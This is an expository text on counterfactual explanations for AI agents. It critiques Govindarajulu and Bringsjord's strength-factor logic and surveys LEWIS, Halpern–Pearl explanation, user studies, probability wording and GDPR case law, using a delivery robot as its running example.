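The system uses a quantified modal logic. "Quantified" means formulas can be about every object or some object, as in "some ticket will win". "Modal" means the logic also has operators that apply to whole statements. The most important here is B(a, t, φ), which means agent a believes φ at time t. Operators can be nested, so the logic can express "John believes that Mary saw rain".

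Treating knowledge or belief as an ordinary predicate leads to contradictions. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) describes an agent who knows that the gun's owner is the murderer but does not know that m, the person who owns the gun, is the murderer. Ordinary logic allows "m" to replace "the gun's owner" anywhere, so it follows that the agent does know m is the murderer. A modal operator blocks this replacement.

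The agent reasons from a background set, written Γ, which contains the formulas it currently accepts. To grade beliefs, the 2017 system borrows a comparison from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A person can believe a statement, believe its negation or withhold judgment, and one of these attitudes can be more reasonable than another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use such comparisons to define five levels of belief, which they call strength factors:

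| Level | Name | Condition for a statement φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding judgment on φ is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Believing φ is more reasonable than believing its negation |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgment |
| 4 | Evident | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and the agent is certain of anything more reasonable to believe |
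| 5 | Certain | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

They prove that a belief at any level also meets the conditions for every lower level. The proof assumes that the comparison is transitive and never holds in both directions.

Some of the definitions cause errors if programmers copy them as printed. The formula for "evident" requires only that *some* statement be either certain or no more reasonable than φ. Since φ is never more reasonable than itself, this requirement is always met, and levels 3 and 4 become the same. Another condition says that Γ proves a belief at a given level exactly when it does not prove the opposite belief at that level. Under this condition, an agent that is not certain a fair coin will land tails must be certain it will land heads. Presumably the condition should only forbid holding both beliefs at the same level.

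### Three ways to compare

Chisholm never defined "more reasonable", and a program needs a definition. The 2017 system has three clauses, which apply in different circumstances:

- The probability clause applies when both statements have a probability. The more probable one is more reasonable.
- The proof clause applies when at least one statement has no probability but Γ proves both. The one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable.
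- The distance clause applies when at least one statement has no probability and Γ does not prove both. The one that requires the smaller change to Γ is more reasonable.

The proof clause is for statements that are hard to assign a precise number, such as "I believe that Jack believes it is raining". The designer can measure a proof by its length or by the time needed to find it. Other logics handle such statements without measuring proofs. In *Epistemic Logic of Likelihood and Belief*, for example, beliefs and comparisons of likelihood can nest to any depth, and an agent that believes one statement must also believe any statement it considers more likely.

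A separate inference rule gives a conclusion the level of its weakest premise, and lets an agent combine beliefs only if their levels differ by no more than a set limit, which is 2 by default. This rule conflicts with the proof clause. It makes anything that follows from premises that are certain also certain, however long the proof, while the proof clause makes a belief with a long proof less reasonable than one with a short proof, so it cannot be certain.

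The distance clause considers sets of formulas to add to Γ, written Θ, and sets to remove, written Λ. It looks for the smallest change such that

(Γ ∪ Θ) − Λ is consistent and proves φ.

The distance from Γ to φ is how much Γ must change to prove φ. If Γ contradicts φ, some formulas must be removed, because adding φ alone would make the set inconsistent. The paper does not specify how to measure the size of the change. One suggestion is to use analogy, so that a new formula is easier to accept if its structure resembles that of formulas already in Γ.

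A murder mystery illustrates the clause. An agent knows that either Alice or Bob committed a murder, that whoever owned the gun at the time did it, and that Alice owned the gun earlier. To prove that Alice is guilty, the agent only has to assume that the gun did not change hands. To prove that she is innocent, it must assume that some event, such as a sale, transferred the gun to Bob. The second assumption is more complex, so there is some presumption that Alice is guilty. If the agent then becomes certain that the gun never changed hands, Γ proves her guilt with no changes. Withholding judgment would require a change, so her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

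This works only because the paper assumes that the agent may add nothing except these two stories. Otherwise the agent could add "Alice did it" or "Alice did not do it". Each is a single formula, so the presumption against her would disappear if distance were a count of formulas.

### A trillion lottery tickets

The main demonstration of the levels is the lottery paradox. A lottery has a trillion tickets, and an agent knows that exactly one will win. The probability that ticket 1 will win is 10⁻¹², lower than that of many disasters people sensibly ignore, so it seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. Combining these beliefs, the agent concludes that no ticket will win. This contradicts its knowledge that one will, and in classical logic a contradiction proves every statement.

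Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that the two beliefs have different strengths. "Some ticket will win" is at level 5. Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, so "this ticket will lose" is at level 2. By the weakest-premise rule, "no ticket will win" is also at level 2. The two beliefs are 3 levels apart, which exceeds the limit, so the agent may not combine them.

Their theorem undermines this solution. An agent that is certain some ticket will win also believes it at level 4. Levels 4 and 2 are close enough to combine, so the agent can prove any statement at level 2. It also believes at level 2 both that some ticket will win and that none will, which the consistency condition forbids.

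If a designer forbids agents from treating a strong belief as a weaker one, an agent cannot reach "no ticket will win". To derive it from "ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose" and so on, the agent needs the fact that there are no other tickets. It is certain of this fact, so the gap is again 3. Under the probability clause, however, this belief should not reach level 2 at all, because the probability that no ticket will win is 0.

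The example also shows how broad the levels are. A ticket that will lose with a probability of 0.999999999999 gets level 2 because that is more than one half. A statement with a probability of 0.66 would also get level 2. If a robot reported only "some presumption in favour", its user could not tell whether the probability was 0.66 or almost 1.

### Rain and a moon made of cheese

For false statements, the paper relies on an intuition. If it did not rain last week, "it rained last week" is false, and so is "the moon is made of cheese", but the statement about rain seems easier to accept. The paper does not calculate the two distances. The simplest measure is to count the formulas added and removed. Suppose Γ contains these six:

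1. The rain gauge stayed dry last week.
2. If the rain gauge stayed dry last week, it did not rain.
3. Astronauts brought back rock from the moon.
4. If astronauts brought back rock from the moon, the moon is not made of cheese.
5. The moon is three times as dense as water.
6. If the moon is three times as dense as water, it is not made of cheese.

To prove that it rained, the agent must remove formula 1 or 2 and add "it rained last week", which makes two changes. The agent has two separate arguments against a moon made of cheese, so it must remove one formula from each and add the statement, which makes three changes. Under the distance clause, rain is therefore more reasonable than a moon made of cheese, which matches the intuition.

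However, the ranking is easy to reverse. Suppose the agent also stores reports from an airport and a neighbour that it did not rain, each with a rule like formula 2. To prove that it rained, the agent must now make four changes, removing three formulas and adding one. The statement that the moon is made of cheese then ranks as more reasonable than the statement that it rained, although the agent has learned nothing about the moon. The count mostly measures how many independent arguments the agent has stored against each statement.

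Rewriting Γ without changing its content can also change the result. If a programmer joins the original six formulas with "and" into one long formula, proving either statement means removing one formula and adding one, so the two statements tie. A better measure might give more weight to removing well-established formulas, but someone would have to supply the weights, much as someone has to supply the ranks in a ranking function.

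### Whether the distance clause applies

A more basic difficulty is that, read literally, the system can't rank the false statements that the distance clause was supposed to handle. That clause applies only when at least one of the two statements has no assigned probability, but in discussing counterfactuals the paper gives both false statements probability 0. The probability clause therefore applies instead, and since 0 is not greater than 0, neither statement is more reasonable.

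Applying the distance clause to beliefs is one way to make it work. The strength factors then compare "the agent believes it rained" with "the agent believes the moon is made of cheese". The system assigns probabilities only to formulas without belief operators, so neither statement has a probability and the clause applies. The paper's formula for counterfactuals does compare beliefs in this way.

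But the formula then measures the distance to a set that proves *it rained*, not one that proves *the agent believes it rained*. Agents can have false beliefs, so "the agent believes it rained" is compatible with a dry gauge. Adding "the agent believes it rained" to the set would prove it, and by the same method every false belief would have a distance of 1. For this fix to work, the designer has to stipulate that the distance to a belief is the distance to what the agent believes.

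The lottery argument does not fit this reading. It gives "ticket 1 will lose" level 2 because losing is more probable than winning, but the agent cannot make this comparison if beliefs have no probabilities. The paper says that the description of the lottery does not prove that ticket 1 will lose, so the distance clause applies. If distance is a count of formulas, "ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 1 will win" are equally distant, since each requires adding one formula and removing none. There is then no presumption that the ticket will lose.

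The designer could instead give each belief the probability of its content. Ticket 1 then gets its presumption, but the beliefs about rain and cheese both get probability 0 and tie. So neither reading supports both the lottery argument and the treatment of false statements.

A reasonable repair is to compare probabilities first and use distance only to break ties at 0. This keeps both applications, and the comparison is transitive as long as every statement has a probability. If some do not, it can run in a circle. Suppose distance counts the symbols in added formulas, and consider three statements that Γ neither proves nor refutes:

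- "Light 1 is working, and light 2 is working", and so on up to light 8, has a probability of 0.9.
- "The lift is broken" is much shorter and has a probability of 0.1.
- A statement of medium length about what Jack believes has no probability.

The statement about the lights is more reasonable than the one about the lift because it is more probable. The one about the lift is more reasonable than the one about Jack because it is shorter, and the one about Jack is more reasonable than the one about the lights for the same reason.

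### An order without levels

Even after the repair, the agent learns only which of two false statements is easier to accept, and cannot use the five levels for either one. Suppose Γ is consistent and proves that φ is false. To prove φ, the agent has to remove enough formulas that the rest no longer refute φ, then add at least one. If it stops after the removals, it can prove neither φ nor its negation, so it is withholding judgment. When distance is the number of changes, withholding judgment therefore always takes fewer changes than believing φ. For "It rained last week", withholding takes one change and believing takes two, so the statement fails to reach even level 1, as does every other statement the agent can refute.

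The grade is also for a single statement, not a conditional. The delivery robot's user did not ask how easy it would be to accept that the robot took the corridor. To get closer to the question, one might compare "the robot took the corridor and was late" with "the robot took the corridor and was on time". Suppose the robot has learned from a camera that the corridor was busy, and Γ contains these formulas:

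1. The robot took the lift.
2. If the robot took the lift, it did not take the corridor.
3. The robot was on time.
4. The corridor was busy.
5. If the robot took the corridor and the corridor was busy, the robot was late (that is, not on time).

The robot can prove that it took the corridor and was late by removing formulas 1 and 3 and adding "the robot took the corridor". It can prove that it took the corridor and was on time by removing formulas 1 and 4 and adding the same statement. Both proofs require three changes, so the two conclusions get the same grade, even though the robot knows that the corridor was busy and would have delayed it.

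The result is worse without the camera. If Γ does not contain formula 4, being on time in the corridor requires two changes, while being late still requires three. The robot would therefore report that being on time was the more reasonable alternative, although its credence in being late should be 0.66. This repeats the error of measuring closeness by counting matching log entries, because the fact that the robot was actually on time counts in favour of its being on time in the corridor.

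Deleting formula 3 before the calculation helps, because the robot's arrival came after its choice of route and might have been different. If the corridor was known to be busy, being late then requires two changes and being on time requires three. If the robot does not know about the crowd, being late and being on time require two changes each. An alarm that makes a crowd probable but not certain does not affect this count.

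### A rule for conditionals

In 2018, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed a rule for whole conditionals. Γ proves "if A had been true, B would have been true" when some part of Γ is consistent with A and, together with A, proves B. (If A contradicts itself, every such conditional holds, as in vacuism.) The rule does not use probabilities, distances, levels or possible worlds, the last of which they reject. For the robot, the relevant part of Γ contains formulas 4 and 5, which, together with "the robot took the corridor", prove that the robot was late.

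The rule completes a formal version of the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle about actions with both good and bad effects. In this version, one condition of the doctrine is split into two parts. The agent must wish it were in a different situation, and must believe that in a different situation it would not perform the action. The software took about 0.8 seconds to derive the wish and 8.4 seconds to derive the counterfactual belief.

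They also tested the software on 16 problems with between 2 and 15 premises. For each problem, they chose a statement that the premises refuted and built three conditionals from it:

| Conditional | Mean time (seconds) | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual that the rule supports | 2.5 | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| A material conditional with a contradiction as its consequent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
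| A counterfactual with a contradiction as its consequent | 19.7 | 1.9 | 120.7 |

The material conditional is always provable because its antecedent is false. The absurd counterfactual tests whether the rule has the same flaw. Its times are long mainly because searches ran until they reached a time limit.

The results show that the method can be fast on small problems. But 15 premises already have 32,768 subsets, and each additional premise doubles the number. The software can save some work by starting with large subsets, because every part of a consistent set is also consistent. No program can test consistency for every set of formulas in this logic, so the software searches for a contradiction and treats the set as consistent if it finds none within the time limit. If the limit is too short, it may accept an inconsistent set, from which any conclusion follows. In the 2017 system, the agent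 must also search through formulas to add. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that finding a practical way to compute the smallest change is one of their harder unsolved problems.

The test did not examine whether the rule also supports the opposite of a counterfactual it has proved. It often does. Suppose Γ contains three formulas:

- not a
- if a, then b
- if a, then not b

Γ is consistent because a is false. The part containing only "if a, then b" is consistent with a and, together with a, proves b. The part containing only "if a, then not b" is also consistent with a, and together they prove not b. The rule therefore supports both "if a had been true, b would have been true" and "if a had been true, b would have been false".

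One of the 16 test problems has the same defect. Its premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The software proves that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human, because it can keep "all humans are mortal" and drop "Socrates is human". But it could equally keep the second premise and drop the first, and the rule then proves that if Socrates were not mortal, he would be human.

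The robot can also prove that it would have been on time. It needs only formula 3, "the robot was on time", which is consistent with the robot having taken the corridor. It could therefore give the manager either answer and support it with a valid proof.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that two counterfactuals with the same antecedent can be combined. For example, if someone would have been well had they gone to the doctor, and would have been happy had they gone, then they would have been both well and happy. The paper doesn't prove this principle, and it cannot hold in general, because in the example with a and b it would require a consistent set that proves both b and its negation.

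Saving conclusions in Γ can also make the rule support counterfactuals it otherwise would not. Suppose Γ contains only "the robot did not take the corridor". The material conditional "if the robot took the corridor, the building collapsed" follows because its antecedent is false. Without that conditional in Γ, the rule does not support "if the robot had taken the corridor, the building would have collapsed". If the software saves the conditional in Γ, the rule can drop the original fact, keep the conditional and use it to prove the collapse. Γ should therefore contain only what the agent learned independently.

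The rule also allows only a weak conclusion when the antecedent contains "or". From "if the robot had taken the corridor or the stairs, it would have been late", it follows only that the robot would have been late by at least one of these routes. The separate conditionals for the corridor and the stairs both provably follow when Γ refutes neither antecedent, but an agent explaining an action normally knows that it took neither route.

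We can prevent opposite answers by considering every largest part of Γ that is consistent with the antecedent and accepting a counterfactual only if all of them support it. The robot could then prove neither that it would have been late nor that it would have been on time, even if it knew the corridor was busy. Choosing the part that requires the fewest removals does not help, because keeping the crowd requires as many removals as keeping the punctual arrival. To get a useful answer, someone has to specify that the crowd would have stayed the same and the arrival might not have. The logic does not supply this information, though a causal model would.

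### What later versions kept

The 2018 paper mentions combining its rule with the strength factors as future work. Later papers developed the levels, but for other purposes.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an agent that receives conflicting reports from other agents, such as drones scanning a building. They redefine "more reasonable" so that, roughly, a statement is more reasonable if more of the other agents believe it. The four levels run from belief by at least one other agent to belief by all of them. Between these, preferring belief to withholding judgment now ranks below preferring belief to disbelief, the reverse of the 2017 order. The definition no longer includes a distance clause. If every agent has seen the delivery robot's log, none believes that the robot took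 the corridor, so that statement ties with "the moon is made of cheese", which none of them believes either.

Giancola's *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (2023) develops the levels into a framework called Cognitive Likelihood and a program, ShadowAdjudicator, that constructs proofs with them. In one example, a driver sees another car accelerate toward a red light. The driver judges it highly likely that the car will go through the light, and waits, without calculating a probability. This is a prediction, and the original probability clause would already apply to it if the driver had a numerical probability.

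A 2023 article from the same group, *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, sets out the levels and some of the rules for reasoning with them, and leaves the full account to Giancola's thesis. The 11 levels run from certainty that a statement is false, through a neutral level called "counterbalanced", to certainty that it is true. The article reserves certainty for mathematics and treats beliefs based on perception as only evident, because the senses can mislead. The 2017 version treated such beliefs as certain.

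The rule for combining beliefs has changed too. A conclusion still gets the level of its weakest premise, but the premises must now be consistent with one another, and their levels can differ by any amount. This handles the lottery better, because the agent cannot combine "some ticket will win" with "no ticket will win", whatever their levels. However, the rule alone does not stop the agent from combining a trillion weak beliefs about losing tickets into the belief that none will win.

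In one of the article's case studies, an agent assesses whether people in a building are preparing a bomb. Its belief that there is a threat starts as counterbalanced and rises to "more likely than not" when radar detects two men beside a device. When a drone shows that the device is a car engine, the agent judges a threat unlikely. The other case studies concern the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, and a robot that solves a board game. The plans for further work cover puzzles about perception, reasoning to the best explanation, and diagrams but, like the case studies, do not return to grading counterfactuals.

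Combining the newer levels with the 2018 rule can still produce a bad explanation. Suppose the delivery robot heard the alarm and therefore believes at the level "likely" that the corridor was busy. It also perceived that it arrived on time, so that belief is evident. If the supposition that it took the corridor does not lower the result, the weakest-premise rule makes "I would have been late" likely at best and "I would have been on time" evident. The robot would then give the wrong answer at the higher level. Before grading, it has to remove its arrival time from Γ, along with any other fact that a different route might have changed.

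## Choosing and wording the explanation for a user

Once the robot has a sound value of 0.66 for being late by the corridor, it still has to decide whether the corridor is the right alternative to mention and how to put that value into words. A poor choice can mislead the manager even if all the calculations were right.

### What the value adds

The sentence "I would have been late by the corridor" doesn't show how much the probability of being late varies between mornings. Suppose the counter at the corridor door recorded very few people. The probability of being late by the corridor is then about 0.19, so the robot would probably have been on time by either route. The lift was still the better choice, because its risk was only 0.1. With both figures, the manager can see that taking the lift was a sensible precaution but probably did not prevent a late delivery.

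A value also gives her something to dispute. If the robot explains that the corridor is busy on 27 of every 41 mornings when the alarm sounds, she can produce footage from that morning or point out that someone replaced the sensor last month. She can also decide how much to rely on the claim. A probability of 0.66 may justify keeping the sensor but not blaming the caterers whose trolleys fill the corridor.

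Suppose the robot gives the same explanation on 300 mornings when the alarm sounded and it arrived on time by the lift. If its model is right, the corridor was busy on about 198 of them.

| Wording | What the robot commits itself to | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have been late." | Being late by the corridor on that particular morning | Footage of a clear corridor, as on about 102 of the 300 mornings |
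| "I would probably have been late." | A probability above one half | A record showing a busy corridor on fewer than about 150 of the mornings |
| "It is about two in three that I would have been late." | A probability near 0.66 | A record showing a busy corridor on, say, 160 or 280 of the mornings |

The unqualified sentence presents a guess as a fact and is false about a third of the time. "Probably" is safe but vague, since it would fit 160 busy mornings as well as 280. "About two in three" gives the manager more information, and a long enough record can show it is wrong. Footage from one clear morning does not refute it, although the robot should then revise its answer for that morning.

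### The nearest changed input

The changed-input explanations introduced earlier select the counterfactual by searching for the smallest change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed them in 2017 with three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it and to show them what to change to get a better result. If x is the actual input, f the model and y′ the desired output, the method looks for an input x′ that minimises

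λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the real input. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The paper's suggested distance d divides the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. Searches that use this distance tend to change only a few variables, which keeps the sentence short.

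The choice of distance can determine whether an explanation is sensible or absurd. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. It predicted a below-average result for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, the nearest input with an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, about twice the maximum on the usual American scale. Under the suggested distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

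For two students recorded as black, the search also changed their race to white. This change is useless as advice, but it is important evidence for anyone contesting the model. An explainer limited to changes people can make would omit it.

These explanations usually carry no probability, since running the model shows what it would have returned. The method also treats the variables as independent, so raising someone's income doesn't change their savings or debts. The paper defends this partly on the grounds that explanations can be used to find errors in the data. If a clerk typed the wrong income, correcting it would not change anything else about the applicant.

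The defence does not apply to an applicant who plans to earn more before applying again. Other facts about her may change along with her income, and the lender may have changed its model by then. It is therefore uncertain whether the higher income would get her the loan, even if it is certain how the current model would respond to the changed form.

### Putting the probability in the sentence

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, object that the smallest changes to an input are often not ones a person could make. Their system, LEWIS, uses a causal diagram. Its explanation template gives the attributes of a person or group, the actual decision, an alternative value for one attribute, and the probability that the decision would have been different with that value.

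In one example, a lender turned down Maeve's loan application. LEWIS gives a 28% probability that the lender would have approved it if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan got his loan, but LEWIS gives a 53% probability that the lender would have turned him down if his credit history had been worse. Maeve's figure is a probability of sufficiency and Irrfan's is a probability of necessity, as defined earlier. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024), which applies LEWIS to credit rating, calls such scores reversal probabilities.

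If the lending algorithm is completely predictable, running it on Maeve's form with only the purpose changed gives a definite yes or no. The 28% comes from uncertainty about what else would have been different if she had wanted furniture, such as the size of the loan.

LEWIS can also explain the influence of attributes that an algorithm does not use. Galhotra and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation of an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to its competitors' stores. People with lower incomes tended to live further away, so the pricing left them worse off. Income would never appear in a search over the algorithm's inputs, but a causal diagram can include it.

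For the delivery robot, the template gives a sentence like "On mornings when the alarm sounds and I arrive on time by the lift, there is a 66% probability that I would have been late by the corridor." This is clumsy, but it makes clear which mornings the 66% applies to.

LEWIS scores a whole attribute as the highest probability over all pairs of its values, which can exaggerate the attribute's importance. If the robot could also have used the stairs, with a 0.2 risk of being late, the score for "route" would stay at 0.66. If the building also had a loading ramp that was closed for repairs, the score would rise to 1, even though nobody would have sent the robot that way.

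An explainer that chooses which alternative to compare its action with can make almost any action look good. The robot should therefore compare its choice with the route the user has in mind and also mention the best alternative it had, such as the stairs.

LEWIS can also recommend actions by finding the easiest change whose probability of sufficiency reaches a threshold the user sets. On a morning when the robot took the corridor and was late, the lift would have got it there on time with probability 0.9. LEWIS would therefore suggest the lift at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.95. The explanation should include the threshold, since "the lift would have worked" leaves out the 10% chance that the robot would still have been late.

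### What the user already knows

A true counterfactual can still be a poor explanation if it gives the listener no new information. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to the situations that a person considers possible. A fact explains an outcome for that person if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurred in every situation the person considers possible.
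2. In each of those situations where the fact holds, it is enough to cause the outcome.
3. No part of the fact would do the job alone.
4. The person does not already know whether the fact is true.

"I took the lift" does not explain the punctual arrival to a manager who has seen the robot get out of the lift, because it fails the fourth condition. She would learn more from the alarm or the crowd. But the route may be informative to someone who knows only that the parcel arrived on time.

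Few everyday explanations fully meet the second condition. Suppose someone notices that Victoria has a tan and learns that she went to the Canary Islands. The holiday explains the tan only if it was sunny there, because otherwise she may have got it at a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation. The explanation's goodness is the probability that the holiday was a cause of the tan, given that she went and has a tan. If the probability of sun is 0.9, the goodness is 0.9.

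They separate an explanation's goodness from its explanatory power, which they measure from the person's point of view before that person learns of the outcome. Explanatory power is the probability, given the proposed explanation, that the outcome will happen and that the explanation will be a cause of it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had used only the probability of the outcome given the explanation. A falling barometer is a powerful explanation of rain on his measure but has a power of 0 on theirs, because forcing the needle up would not stop the rain.

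In the robot's original causal model, taking the lift causes a punctual arrival only when the corridor is busy. For someone who knows the parcel was on time but not which way it came, the measures for "the robot took the lift" are as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the explanation is true | P(lift, given on time) = 0.369/0.929 | 0.40 |
| Goodness | P(busy, given lift and on time) = 0.243/0.369 | 0.66 |
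| Explanatory power (Halpern and Pearl) | P(busy and on time, given lift) = 0.243/0.41 | 0.59 |
| Explanatory power (Gärdenfors) | P(on time, given lift) = 0.369/0.41 | 0.90 |

The goodness is again 0.66, the probability that the lift was necessary. Gärdenfors's value is 0.90, the probability that the robot is on time given that it took the lift. The robot is on time on 92.9% of all mornings, so learning that it took the lift makes a punctual arrival slightly less likely. Gärdenfors requires an explanation to raise the probability of the outcome, so on his account taking the lift does not explain the punctual arrival.

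However, goodness depends on how the designer sets up the model. So far, the crowd has been a background factor. If it becomes an ordinary variable, the definition of cause in *Causes and Explanations* lets the designer test the lift by imagining a crowd that was not there. Without the lift, the robot would have been late in that crowd, so the lift counts as a cause of the punctual arrival even when the corridor was clear. The goodness then rises from 0.66 to 1, although the building has not changed. An explainer that reports whether the lift made the difference should therefore use the probability of necessity, which is the same in both models.

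Naming an unknown cause can also create an explanation where there was none. In Halpern and Pearl's example, a television has no picture, and some failures of this kind have no known cause. If the model's designer adds a variable for the unknown cause, that variable can serve as the explanation. Similarly, a robot that blames an unexplained delay on "a hold-up" tells the user nothing new.

### When the agent does not know enough

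The robot's knowledge limits what it can explain. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) considers agents that carry out sequences of actions with incomplete knowledge. In the simplest case, a counterfactual explanation is another plan that the agent could have carried out and that would have reversed the outcome, while staying as close as possible to the original plan.

The suggested measures of closeness need work. One is the difference in the number of actions. In Belle's example, a robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it. The proposed counterfactual omits the repair, which leaves the object broken and makes the plan one action shorter. But if the robot picks the object up again instead of repairing it, the object is also left broken and the plan is as long as the original. This plan therefore counts as closer, even though its last action is pointless. For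 the delivery robot, any two routes with the same number of steps are at distance 0, however different they are. Counting the actions that differ would be a better start.

The treatment of missing knowledge is more useful. Suppose a robot drops an object without knowing that it is glass. The object breaks, but the robot cannot infer this. One explanation identifies a missing action, checking the material first. Another identifies a missing fact, that the object is glass, which the user can tell the robot. Similarly, a manager with footage can tell the delivery robot that the corridor was busy, and the robot can then conclude that it would have been late.

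This account does not use probabilities. The robot cannot know from the alarm alone whether it would have been late by the corridor, so the definition yields no answer about the corridor until someone supplies the missing fact. Until then, the robot can use the causal model's 0.66 to say something useful.

Before a system goes into use, its designer may want a guarantee that explanations will be available. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) expresses such guarantees in a logic of time, knowledge and counterfactuals. In its example, applicants seek jobs from a recruiter with particular preferences. The main requirement is that whenever an applicant gets no offer, they know of some attributes with which they might have got one.

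Finkbeiner and Siber compare two versions of the system. The recruiter chooses the same way in both, but one lets applicants see the recruiter's preferences after the decision. Only that version meets the requirement, because in the other a rejected applicant knows only that something should have been different. They also define a weaker requirement for that kind of knowledge. They prove that a program can check any requirement in their logic for a system with finitely many states. Their method can be extremely slow when a formula nests many knowledge and counterfactual operators, but their own requirements nest only a few.

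Similarly, one might require the delivery robot always to know whether it might have been late if it had taken the corridor. A robot with a reliable camera meets this requirement, but one with only the alarm does not, because the alarm sometimes sounds when the corridor is clear. However, "might" is a low standard. If a busy corridor delayed the robot only 1% of the time, the robot would still know that it might have been late, so it could meet the requirement with an explanation that greatly overstated the lift's benefit. Finkbeiner and Siber leave combining their approach with probability to future work.

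Gender is one of the attributes in the hiring example, so a woman could satisfy the requirement by knowing that she might have got the job if she had been a man. A designer can use the logic to exclude such alternatives for a particular agent, which is sensible when the explanation is meant as advice. An explainer that helps people contest decisions should keep them, as with the law students.

### How people respond

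Researchers have proposed over 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations but have seldom tested them on users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers included any user testing. Their own experiment had 127 volunteers and a simulated app that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving from their weight, units drunk, drinking time, gender and whether their stomach was full.

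In the first phase, participants predicted the app's decision for a series of cases and saw the correct answer after each prediction. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Others saw a causal explanation (he was over because he drank 5 units), and a control group saw only a description of the result. In the second phase, everyone predicted decisions for new cases without feedback or explanations.

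People who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group but no more accurately than people who saw causal explanations, though they were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more than the causal group did. Participants also found explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to understand than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. Warren and colleagues worry that people may come to trust an app without understanding it any better, so high satisfaction scores are weak evidence that an explanation works.

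Counterfactuals can help more when people are making their own decisions. *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, a thesis on the same kind of task, finds that people made more accurate decisions after seeing counterfactual explanations than after seeing causal ones. In one experiment, 173 participants said whether they would drive, or handle a chemical, given certain facts. The benefit came from cases with a good outcome, where the counterfactual mentioned the bad outcome that could have happened. Causal explanations worked better for bad outcomes. This gives some support to using a counterfactual for the delivery robot, which arrived on time and is explaining how it could have been late.

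The advantage disappeared when the AI system's decisions were wrong. Counterfactual explanations can also influence whether people choose safe or risky options, according to findings described in Byrne's *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*. An overconfident "I would have been late" could therefore make a manager too cautious about the corridor on other days.

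The explanations in the driving and chemical experiments included no probabilities, so the results do not show whether adding "about two in three" would help or confuse people. David Over and colleagues found in 2007 that the probabilities people gave to causal conditionals, including counterfactuals, were close to their conditional probabilities for the consequent given the antecedent. This is evidence that people can judge how probable a counterfactual is, and it suggests that users will understand a number attached to "if I had taken the corridor". It does not show whether they would interpret that number as the probability when the robot is forced into the corridor (0.66) or when it is observed there (0.05).

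### Words, numbers and ranges

Words for probability mean different things to different people. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Kent later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If a robot says "there was a serious possibility of being late", one manager could likewise take it to mean 20% and another 80%.

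Defining the words helps only if people use the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90% and "likely" for at least 66%. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers often took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The robot's unrounded value of 0.6585 falls just below the threshold for "likely", but a fixed boundary between words may matter little to a decision. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's strength factors would be too broad to use as wording for users.

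The number should be no more precise than the evidence. A user who reads "65.85%" could assume that the robot has measured crowds and alarms far more accurately than it has. "About two in three" is better, or "between 60% and 75%" if the designer can defend only the range from 0.62 to 0.73.

It also helps to name the fact that the robot is unsure of. The robot might tell the manager:

> I took the lift because the alarm sounded. If the corridor was busy, I would have been late had I taken it at 9:02. Given the alarm, the probability that it was busy is about two in three. The risk of being late by the lift was one in ten.

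This makes clear that the two-in-three chance refers to the crowd, not to whether a busy corridor causes a delay. It also shows the manager what evidence would resolve the uncertainty. If a busy corridor only sometimes delays the robot, the reply should include how often it does.

### What European law asks for

In 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The regulation mentions one only in Recital 71, which is not binding. The EU Court of Justice has since read the binding articles more broadly, in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

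Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court added that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result. The judgment does not require this kind of changed-input counterfactual, or a probability for it.

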